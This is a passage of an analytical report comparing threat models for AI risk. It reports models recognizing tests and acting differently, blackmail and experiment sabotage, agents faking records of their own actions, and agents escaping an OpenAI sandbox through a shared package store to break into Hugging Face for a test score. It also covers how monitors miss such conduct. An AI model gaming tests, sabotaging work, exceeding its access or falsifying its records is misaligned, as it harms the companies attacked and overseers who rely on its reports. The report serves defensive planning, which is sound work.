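All these experiments are less informative if models can tell they are being tested. In 500 further runs of the blackmail scenario, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real. It called the situation a test in 65% of the runs. It used blackmail in 6.5% of those runs, compared with 55% of the runs in which it called the situation real.

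This is a correlation, and a model's stated view may not be what drives its behavior. Lynch and colleagues cite a more direct test. When researchers suppressed the internal activity that represents test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7%. Awareness made little difference to Gemini's sabotage. Gemini secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs where it suspected a test and in 4 of the other 8.

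Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI describes models that correctly recognize a safety test but wrongly infer that it rewards following every instruction. A model that appears malicious may therefore be trying and failing to score well.

In tests by Neo Research, Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on a measure of recognizing a test and adjusting to it, GLM 5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open-weight models for deception, cheating and similar behavior and found it in 14–73% of cases, depending on the model. Newer generations did much better, but the researchers could not rule out that they had only improved at spotting tests. The testing group Apollo Research gave Claude Opus 4.6's strong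 awareness of being tested as one reason it couldn't properly assess the model, according to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

Suppose a planner thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has hidden hostile goals. A harmless model passes a certain test 99% of the time and a hostile one 30% of the time. If the model passes, the planner can lower the estimate to 0.3%. But if a hostile model always recognizes the test and passes as often as a harmless one, the estimate stays at 1%, however many such tests the model passes.

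A model could also adapt to its training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) reviewed transcripts of standard tests at Apollo Research. They noticed that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions might change future models, although the tasks didn't mention training. In some cases it reasoned that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later.

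It seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman think the habit probably grew out of training that rewarded models for working out what would score well. They are still worried, because a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended.

### From "very low" to "low"

In a February report, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". In April, it still believed that Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, had no dangerous and consistent goals of its own. In August, it raised its risk estimate to "low". According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, and had disclosed in June that three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests.

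These ratings are Anthropic's judgments of its own products. They also don't show whether AI risk is best modeled as an adversary, because Anthropic's definition of the threat covers models that pursue dangerous goals, whether persistently or occasionally, and models that make innocent mistakes where the stakes are high. More incidents of any of these kinds would justify a higher rating.

### Defenses that hold after the opponent responds

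Least privilege means giving each agent only the permissions that its current task requires. It works well against an opponent because it can remove whole branches of the attack tree. In the blackmail scenario, the agent needed both its access to everyone's email and its ability to send messages without approval. Gemini could plant its file because it could write to a folder from which the training program loaded data without checking the contents.

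Several layers of defense are much stronger than one if they fail independently. If two independent monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, only 1% get past both. But if half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot they share, perhaps because they run on the same model, about 5% get past both. An opponent that knows about the blind spot will act only there and get through every time, so the average miss rate is a poor guide to how often it will succeed.

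The biased judges are an example of a shared blind spot. If one copy of a model sabotages an experiment it objects to, another copy reviewing the work may have the same objection. A planner should therefore use at least one layer of a different kind, such as a fixed limit on permissions, a model from another developer or a person.

The third defense is to rely on evidence that the system can't influence. In Gemini's case, the team leader learned of the sabotage by asking direct questions, which Gemini happened to answer truthfully. A separate program could have taken a digital fingerprint of the file that the training run loaded, saved it in a log that Gemini couldn't edit, and compared it with the fingerprint of the approved version, so that the company didn't have to depend on Gemini's honesty to detect the sabotage.

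For the same reason, random checks should look the same as ordinary work until they are over. Tests for sabotage should also measure whether the model can tell them apart from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) did this with four models.

### Where the adversary model misleads

A planner who lists an AI opponent's goals may come to believe that the AI has those goals. In the tests, goals often came from the prompt. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, including opposed ones, it leaked documents with each goal, at rates from 2% to 84%. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors false measurements, and that the goals in its prompt significantly influenced its deceptive behavior. If a model had firm goals of its own, its behavior should depend less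 on the prompt.

Some attack routes need an AI's goal to last longer than others. An agent that pursues a bad goal for only one afternoon can still delete a database, so least privilege is worth having whether or not goals persist. Planting data to influence later models might take months, and the same goal would have to last across thousands of separate sessions. There is much less evidence that goals last this long, and GLM-5.3's reasoning about future models is only a hint of it. A planner can rank the routes in the attack tree by how long a goal would have to last, and spend less on defending against those that need it to last longest.

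The adversary model can also justify unlimited caution. Misbehavior by an AI system confirms the suspicion, but good behavior doesn't remove it, because a clever opponent would also behave well, so no test result could justify giving the system more freedom. Planners can avoid this by writing down in advance what they assume the opponent can do, what observation would change the plan, and what they give up by taking the precaution. In the two-target game, preparing for an opponent was worthwhile if the probability of facing one was above 11%. If the payment system were worth 5 instead of 10, the threshold would be about 31%, and a planner who was fairly confident in the AI system could reasonably guard against accidents instead.

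Someone looking for a schemer can also overlook ordinary failures. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, the founder of a failing company asked an agent to tidy up records that showed a suspicious payment to him. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13. The models often showed no sign that they had noticed the fraud. They were obeying a dishonest user, so a monitor that looked for disobedience would have missed the tampering.

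*Training Agents on the Aftermath of Their Actions* suggests another ordinary explanation for recent incidents. An agent may be able to explain what damage an action would do but give that knowledge little weight after trying for a long time to get past an obstacle. If so, training and pauses before irreversible steps would help more than keeping the monitoring secret.

Safeguards can also fail through human error, without an AI system outwitting anyone. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests.

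### Bargaining with the opponent

If an AI system does weigh consequences, defenders could also change what it stands to gain, as the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They expect people and highly capable AI systems with different goals to face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, although both would be better off if neither did.

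In "AI Rights for Human Safety", Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. Humans and AI systems could then make small trades over a long period, and whichever side attacked would lose all future trade. The proposal is meant to protect people, and they think that a right not to be harmed would do little for human safety on its own.

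Suppose trade with people is worth 10 a year to an AI system, and the system values each year at 90% of the year before, so the trade is worth 100 in total. If a successful takeover is worth 150 and a failed one nothing, an attack with a 50% chance of success is worth 75, and the system prefers to trade. At an 80% chance, the attack is worth 120, and the system prefers to attack. A bargain based on trade is therefore least reliable when the system is strongest, which is when people would most need it. Trade may also become less valuable to AI systems as they need human work less.

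It is also unclear who the other party to a contract would be. A contract depends on that party still existing and wanting the same things when payment is due, but today's models run as many copies, take much of their purpose from a prompt and have successors within months. Property rights would also give an AI system money to spend on computing power or human helpers, which works against the principle of least privilege. These objections are too strong for planners to count legal rights as a defense for current systems.

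AI agents can make and keep bargains, at least with each other. In several runs of Anthropic's experiment with conflicting tasks, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a contest for the fastest program, and the losers conceded. But the agent working in the programming language most likely to win had looked for criteria that would favor it while appearing neutral. The losers also abandoned their users' instructions without asking them.

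A more modest offer, which needs no change in the law, is an official option to decline. When Lynch and colleagues gave the AI judges this option, Mythos Preview's rate of false labels fell from 86% to 4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 82% to 27%. The option is easy to provide and lets the operator see where the model disagrees. But the Claude judges mostly declined, and none gave the correct label, so the operator would still have needed another judge.

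## One incident under the three models: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents escaped a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs the public website for sharing AI models. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and they broke in to get a passing score, though nobody had told them to. The pathogen, weapon and adversary models each explain part of what happened, and each implies a different day when somebody should have stepped in.

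### From a note in May to a break-in in July

OpenAI ran such tests in sandboxes, many of them without internet access. The agents could still install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted. The store could reach the internet, and agents in separate sandboxes shared it.

In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first message between agents to May 12. During training, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note in the store asking others for it. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through the store. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the notes and going online.

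On June 11, OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" research model, according to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison. Messages from earlier models were still readable then. On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

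The agents' traffic crashed the store on July 4. OpenAI investigated, closed the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which also erased the messages. It believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Tests resumed on July 7, and by the end of July 8 agents were online again and had built a new message board by a different method.

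On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face logins exposed in a public dataset and posted them for the other agents. From July 11 to July 13, agents used stolen logins and new flaws to run commands on 41 of the company's dataset servers and copy four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level control across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had driven "end to end". The company did not yet know whose system it was. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face on July 20 and disclosed its part on July 21.

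### What outside investigators found

OpenAI allowed an investigation by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the persistent research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

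Many of these agents had tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym were unsolved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret answer to any task. They did not submit the answers because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. By its classification,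 97 aimed to get information about the scorer or access to it, 89 aimed to get solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 aimed to help other agents.

OpenAI set the investigation's dates, and the agreed questions did not cover how the behavior arose in training or whether the company's safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

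The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. The message count comes from stored files and is fairly reliable, but the figures on motives are less reliable because the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail.

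### The pathogen model: close the channel in May

These agents spread knowledge of the board, the methods posted there and, eventually, the project of attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI launched the agents itself, so they did not multiply on their own. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there, and after six hours 76 had. On July 11, after an agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

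Epidemiologists would call this a common-source outbreak, like illness among people who drink from one contaminated well. The agents picked up the methods from the board, so it is hard to say which agent infected which, and the reproduction number is of little use. The obvious defense is to close the board.

A planner using this model would have reacted on May 13, when other agents began finding the notes and writing their own. That was 59 days before the break-in. The planner would have given each agent its own package store, or stopped agents from writing anything that another agent could read.

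OpenAI did something close to this by accident in July, when it wiped the store. Two days later the agents were using a new board. One reason is that training had rewarded some agents for using improvised channels, as OpenAI found when it reviewed the records. By July the habit was in the model's weights, so every new agent started with it. The agent that started the main board did so independently, about five hours after others had started a different one. Two separate origins in one day point to a continuing source, which in this case was the model.

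Closing the channel in May might have worked better, because the persistent model had not yet begun its training. But agents with impossible tasks would still have had a reason to look for another way out.

The pathogen model explains how agents took on goals from one another. OpenAI describes one agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's system, reasoned that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. A few agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left, much as some hosts resist an infection. The pathogen model cannot explain why the agents chose Hugging Face or how they divided the work once they were there.

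### The weapon model: a dangerous tool and nobody who meant harm

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. Under the weapon model, that is the main hazard, and the early sign came on June 26, when agents used a previously unknown flaw to take control of the store. This showed that they could defeat the kind of software that was supposed to contain them.

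The standard defenses are to restore the safeguards, guard the weights and limit who can run the model. Safeguards would probably have helped a great deal. In later tests by OpenAI, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the standard ChatGPT instructions and surrounding software. But a company can't measure a model's full hacking ability with the hacking filters on, so in practice this advice means removing safeguards only inside a much stronger sandbox.

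The weapon model assumes an attacker, so when nobody is willing to do harm, its formula puts the expected damage at zero. Hugging Face understandably responded as it would to a criminal. It hired forensic experts and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. The attack was traced to a group of researchers who had wanted to measure something. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

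The incident still matters for the next estimate of misuse because it is evidence that models can carry out a long break-in at a real company. OpenAI expects attackers to use groups of agents like these deliberately. If they do, the number of willing people will no longer be zero. Hugging Face's repairs, such as closing the flaws and replacing the stolen logins, would also help against those attackers.

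### The adversary model: stop the run on June 27

A security engineer who treated the agents as an adversary would have had grounds for concern as early as May 8, when an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to get online by attacking the package store, and failed. The clearest sign was the alert of June 27, two weeks before the break-in. By then the agents had administrator rights, a private channel and a foothold in the network. The engineer would have stopped the run, cut off all access at once and asked what the agents would try next. After the repairs of July 6, the engineer would have expected the agents to find a new route, and kept the tests closed until a second, independent barrier was in place.

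Much of the later behavior fits this model. Agents handed out assignments, used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid getting in each other's way, and began to sign messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. Wijk and colleagues also found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had faked part of the record of its own actions. All the fakes they found were small tests.

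OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but the investigators found faked material in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two reports may describe different logs. Until somebody clears this up, a planner should assume that an agent with this much access can falsify some of the evidence about itself.

The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and get past automated security checks, which are odd targets for an opponent's deception. The investigators saw only rare and weak attempts to mislead people. The agents also wrote their plans quite openly in their reasoning. When one suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset from a hijacked account, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, meaning manipulation of a person. However, no agent tried to alert a human, and only three to six considered it.

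The motive is the hardest part to fit. The agents carried out a serious attack just to get a test score, so defenders were right not to wait for evidence of a larger goal. But security planners often assume that the opponent knows the whole defense. An opponent who knew how OpenAI scored the test would have submitted the answer on the first night, with no reason to attack Hugging Face. The agents attacked because they were wrong about the scorer, and an attack tree built for a well-informed opponent would have left out this attack.

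A test score also doesn't explain why several agents ran experiments that were likely to crash their own runs so that others could learn from the results. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate on shared tasks, and believes the unauthorized communication began as an extension of that training. That is plausible, but the outside investigators did not examine the training.

### Sorting OpenAI's remedies

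OpenAI announced a long list of changes in August. Most of them follow from one of the three models, but two do not.

| Remedy | Model it follows from | What it might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate risky test programs from shared services and the internet | Pathogen | No common place for notes |
| Train models to distrust instructions from unverified agents | Pathogen | Fewer agents joining the attack |
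| Tighten access to model weights | Weapon | Little, since nobody stole or misused them |
| Monitor the models' reasoning and alert staff at any hour | Adversary | An earlier warning |
| Add independent barriers that a compromised program can't alter | Adversary | No single flaw leading to the internet |
| Reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely | None | Less reason to cheat |
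| Set clear rules on who must respond and who can stop a run | None | Possibly a different decision on June 27 |

The sorting is rough, since separation also hinders an adversary and a fast shutdown helps under any model. The last two remedies still address the causes most directly, because impossible tasks led the agents to look for ways around the test, and people who had an accurate alert let the run continue.

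OpenAI says its present monitoring would have caught the activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. But it had also used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitors better at recognizing this kind of behavior, so they may do worse on the next case. The page would also have helped only if the person who received it stopped the run.

### Anthropic's tests and the case for plain error

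After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model broke into real organizations' systems. Each time, Claude was told to break into a fictional target and find hidden information, and that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that had built the tests.

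In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the third, an unreleased model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it identified the target as real.

None of the three models fits these cases well. Nothing spread, because each run involved a single agent. No person intended any harm. The agents did not break out, because they already had access to the internet, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide their actions. In July, Anthropic judged the cases "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. That makes them mistakes, like the overloaded power line in Shah and colleagues' example. They have ordinary remedies: checking the network connection before the test and telling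 the model which systems it may attack.

In September, Anthropic partly withdrew this reading and attributed the first three cases in part to recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It had also found a fourth case in August, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

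Mythos 5 was the most concerning model. It kept stating that it was in a simulation, so Anthropic's researchers reran it from points in the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real. It still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw the same outputs without the earlier history, were much more likely to conclude that the outputs came from a real system. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

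Describing the network correctly may not be enough either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 was meant to have internet access and still took unauthorized actions online.

Error remains the best single explanation, because all four cases depended on the same misconfiguration and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented them. But it explains Opus 4.7's behavior better than Mythos 5's. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company and wrongly assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers added signs that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, as one would expect if it had made a mistake. Error fits Mythos 5 less well because it had most of the facts it needed and explained them away.

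Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. OpenAI's plan relies heavily on monitors that read reasoning. Such monitors should work well on agents that write openly about cheating, as the July agents did, but less well on an agent whose reasoning contains a convincing excuse.

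### Hindsight

The early signs in this account are easy to pick out because we know what followed. On May 13 the notes were a handful of odd files in a busy store. Suppose 200 alerts a year look like the one on June 27, and one of them comes before a break-in. Stopping the run for two days after each alert would mean losing 400 days of testing to prevent one break-in. That may well be worth it, but the decision is harder than it looks in hindsight.

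A single incident is also weak evidence for choosing between models. Suppose events like these are twice as likely under the adversary model as under the pathogen model. A planner who had thought the two models equally likely to be right should then raise the adversary model's probability only from 50% to 67%. This incident combined impossible tasks, very large computing budgets and a shared package store, and the next one may involve none of them. A company that had rebuilt its defenses around secret message boards would have missed all four of Anthropic's cases.

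A fairer comparison would give planners the records of several test runs, some harmless and some not, each cut off at the first alert. Planners using each model would write down what they expected to happen next and whether they would stop the run, before learning how it ended.

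## Choosing between the models and combining them

Planners can rarely run such a comparison before committing money and people, but they can still narrow the choice by asking three questions about their scenario.

| Question | Model to use if the answer is yes | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the harm keep growing without new human acts? | Pathogen | Records that trace new cases to earlier ones, or new cases after the person responsible has lost access |
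| Must a person intend it? | Weapon | Whether the same agent causes the same harm when its task is an ordinary one |
| Does its source change its behavior in response to defenses? | Adversary, if the source is an AI system | A comparison of machines that have a new defense with machines that don't |

A rising number of cases doesn't prove that the harm grows by itself. A criminal who launches 10 agents on Monday, 20 on Tuesday and 40 on Wednesday produces the same curve as agents that double daily. The team can tell the two apart by cutting off the criminal's access on Wednesday night. If 80 new cases appear on Thursday anyway, the agents are probably spreading without help.

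The question about intent is whether the harm requires a person who intends it. Even if a criminal started this incident, an ordinary user might have been able to start it too. Suppose the team gives the same agent an ordinary task 200 times in a sandbox, and five runs end in the same harm. Vetting users would not prevent those five. If no run ends in harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

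The team can test whether the source responds to a defense by installing it on a randomly chosen half of the machines. Suppose each half had been suffering 100 attacks a week. If attacks on the protected half fall to 20 and attacks on the other half rise to 180, the source has shifted its attacks to the unprotected machines. If the unprotected half stays at 100, there is no sign of a response yet. If a person is responding, the planner should keep the weapon model but work out that person's best reply to each defense.

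A red team can play the source in a scenario that hasn't happened yet. Shah and colleagues suggest telling the red team everything about the defenses, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in. They also suggest keeping it separate from the people who built the defenses, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots.

If more than one answer is yes, more than one model is needed. If all three answers are no, the harm is probably a mistake or a slow social change, and none of the models fits.

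### When the answer is unknown

An organization that can't answer a question usually falls back on its habits. Health agencies assume by default that every epidemic is natural, according to *Converging and emerging threats to health security*, and no public health system exists to tell natural epidemics from unnatural ones.

The Grunow–Finke tool, the most widely used for this, scores an outbreak against weighted criteria. In *Recalibration of the Grunow–Finke Assessment Tool*, Chen, Chughtai and MacIntyre (2019) tested it on 11 past outbreaks, eight of them known to be unnatural. The tool recognized only three of the eight (38%). An investigator who had put the chance of an unnatural cause at 10% should still have put it at about 6% after a negative result.

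Chen and colleagues then changed the criteria and weights until they had a version that sorted all 11 outbreaks correctly. They tested 238 versions on so few outbreaks that one might have fitted by luck, and they checked the chosen version on only two more. A company that builds a checklist from a few AI incidents will have the same problem.

*Analysis of COVID-19 outbreak origin in China in 2019* rejects two other sorting methods partly because they have no category for accidents. A form for AI incidents should therefore also let investigators record that nobody intended the harm and nothing was adapting.

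While a question is open, the team can start with measures that help whatever the answer is, such as disconnecting affected machines, copying the logs to a place the agent can't reach and replacing stolen passwords. To choose other measures, it needs a list of the causes that the evidence still allows. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe two ways to get such a list wrong. One is "incredible certitude", a firm belief without a credible basis, and the other is to ignore credible information and treat almost anything as possible. Health agencies make the first error when they assume a natural cause, and a security team makes the second when it prepares equally for every explanation it can imagine.

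### Three models for one event

The models can also describe successive stages of one event, in which a person releases an AI agent, the agent spreads, and it then adapts to the defense. Air and colleagues consider it plausible that even people with few resources could soon release such an agent. The smaller AI models that copied themselves in the researchers' tests run on a single rented chip for $1–2 an hour.

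Once someone releases a self-spreading program, their intentions may no longer matter. In 1988, a graduate student released the Morris worm, apparently expecting it to be harmless, and it spread far more aggressively than he had planned. Vetting him or the threat of prosecution could have helped prevent the release, but neither would have removed the worm from infected machines.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a planner should combine the stages. Two people a year try to release an agent, and each has a 10% chance of succeeding. The agent normally has an R of 0.8, so one release infects five machines before the agent dies out. There is a 10% chance that the agent adapts, in which case it infects all 500 machines on the network. Each infected machine costs $10,000.

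The expected loss is 0.2 × (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 500) × $10,000, or $109,000 a year.

| Change | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| None | $109,000 |
| Faster removal lowers the normal R from 0.8 to 0.6 | $104,500 |
| Better safeguards halve the chance that the agent adapts | $59,500 |
| Separate networks halve the number of machines an adapting agent can reach | $59,000 |
| Tighter access halves the number of successful releases | $54,500 |

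A planner who used only the pathogen model would expect a loss of $10,000 and might choose faster removal, because it halves the size of a normal outbreak. But faster removal cuts the real expected loss by only 4%, since most of the loss comes from the rare agent that adapts.

### Where the defenses conflict

Using several models gets harder when they recommend opposite things.

| Choice | Pathogen model | Weapon model | Adversary model |
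|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents openly or keep them secret | Open | Secret until there is a fix | Secret |
| Run many different systems or a few guarded ones | Many | Few | Few, with barriers of different kinds |
| Give defenders wide or restricted access to powerful AI | Wide | Restricted | Restricted |
| Publish safety tests or hide them | Publish | Publish results, hide dangerous details | Hide |

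**Open reporting or secrecy.** Under the pathogen model, open reports shorten an outbreak by warning other companies. Under the adversary model, the opponent may read the reports and learn how the defenders caught it. Under the weapon model, the answer is less definite. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that it depends on whether attackers would have found the information anyway, whether they can use it, and whether defenders have a fix they can distribute easily.

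Software flaws do well on this test, since a patch often takes only weeks to write and then installs automatically. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Nuclear secrets are an extreme case, because the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

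The usual compromise in computer security is to tell the software's maker about a flaw first and the public later. OpenAI's GPT-6 found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser and developed attack code for 948 flaws in the core of Linux. The software's owners had received reports of the flaws and patches were in place, according to *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026).

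Biosecurity researchers Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, which sorts data about pathogens into five levels. The vast majority would stay unrestricted, and the strictest controls would cover data that could teach an AI model what makes a virus more dangerous than its known forms. If a pathogen caused a serious outbreak, they would lift the restrictions on its data, because sharing would then do more good than harm.

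A company could divide its incident reports in a similar way. It would immediately tell everyone which files to look for and which connections to close, but share the text of a malicious instruction only with vetted security teams. It would keep its detection method private until it had a second one.

**Many systems or a few.** Suppose a company can run one well-guarded system with a 2% yearly chance of a break-in, or divide the work among four different systems with a 5% chance each. With four systems, the chance of at least one break-in rises to 19%. But if break-ins are independent, the chance that all four systems are broken into in the same year is less than 1 in 100,000.

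The choice between a single guarded system and a variety of systems depends on what the company is protecting. A thief needs only one copy of an AI model's weights, so the weapon model favors the single guarded system. A hospital that has to keep its computers running cares more about losing them all at once, so the pathogen model favors variety. Variety helps less under the adversary model, since the break-ins may not be independent.

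Biosecurity uses both approaches. Only two laboratories officially hold live smallpox virus, while vaccine makers use several different technologies. For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend "trusted research environments", where approved scientists send their programs to a guarded computer and receive only checked results. Health researchers in England already work this way with patient records. An AI company could keep its weights at a few guarded sites that many people use remotely, and run its monitoring and backups on different software.

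**Wide access or restriction.** The pathogen model supports giving powerful AI to defenders widely, since every organization that can't find and fix its flaws is a susceptible host. In the weapon model, the risk is that some of those defenders may be criminals, or may lose their accounts to criminals. Another risk, in the adversary model, is that more copies of a capable system, working with broad permissions, have more chances to do something unauthorized.

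In April 2026, Anthropic was giving Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organizations, while OpenAI planned to open a more permissive model to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). OpenAI's answer to the risk was to expand access in step with verification. It also committed $10 million in credits to a grant program for defenders, noting that not every organization has a round-the-clock security team (OpenAI, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026).

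As access widens, vetting becomes less likely to keep out every bad user. If one vetted account in 1,000 ends up with a bad user, the chance of having at least one is 4% with 40 accounts and more than 99% with 5,000. A company that chooses wide access therefore has to assume that some users are hostile and catch them by monitoring.

By November, OpenAI had become more cautious with its strongest tools. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that the company offered GPT-6 Cyber first to a small number of approved customers because of concerns about misuse. The model checks in with OpenAI more often for high-risk requests. OpenAI had also angered some members of its program for defenders by telling them that it would use data from their sessions even if they had opted out. It later said that they could still opt out of training and that it would use the data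 only to prevent abuse. Monitoring has drawbacks for defenders too, and some may prefer a weaker, unmonitored tool.

A time limit on restrictions is another possible compromise. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", in which defenders can strengthen their systems before advanced attack capabilities become widely available. This argument supports a temporary restriction that gives defenders a head start, but not a permanent one.

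Biology is further behind. *BioTIER* (2026) recommends opening some sensitive content to verified scientists, but notes that nobody has systematically set up such verification for AI. Verification matters more in biology because models trained on genes and proteins can't recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Most of the protection therefore has to come from controls outside the model.

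**Published or hidden tests.** Under the pathogen model, publishing a test is useful because every organization can run it on its own systems, like a diagnostic kit. Under the adversary model, publishing a test undermines it, because an AI system may recognize the test and behave differently. The weapon model also gives a reason to hide the details, since a test for dangerous knowledge usually contains some of that knowledge.

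Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem. They screen orders for dangerous sequences, but AI can redesign a toxin so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) tested four screening tools on about 700,000 fragments cut from 5,505 such designs. Two tools reliably caught fragments as short as 50 DNA letters without further changes, and the other two improved after updates. Wittmann and colleagues published the method and results, but anyone who wants the fragments has to apply to IBBIS, an international biosecurity organization.

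Cryptography offers another way to share a test without revealing its contents. SecureDNA, a free screening system, encrypts both the customer's order and its own database of dangerous sequences before comparing them. This keeps customers' designs private and prevents anyone from using the database as a guide to building weapons, as *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains.

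Keeping the details of a defense secret also helps when an opponent could practice against it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe Grover, an AI model that wrote fake news and could also detect it. When its developers used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect afterwards. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way.

A developer could publish half the questions in an AI safety test and keep the other half secret. If a model behaves well on 98% of the published questions but only 80% of the secret ones, the gap suggests that it has learned the published questions. This works only if the two halves are equally hard. Even then, a model could recognize the general style of both.

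### Dividing a budget among the models

A company with a limited budget has to choose between defenses even when they are compatible. This table uses invented figures to show what a company would lose under each threat, depending on how it had spent its budget. The number in brackets is the *regret*, the loss minus the smallest loss any option would have given under the same threat.

| Where the money goes | Spread | Misuse | AI opponent | Largest regret |
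|---|---|---|---|---|
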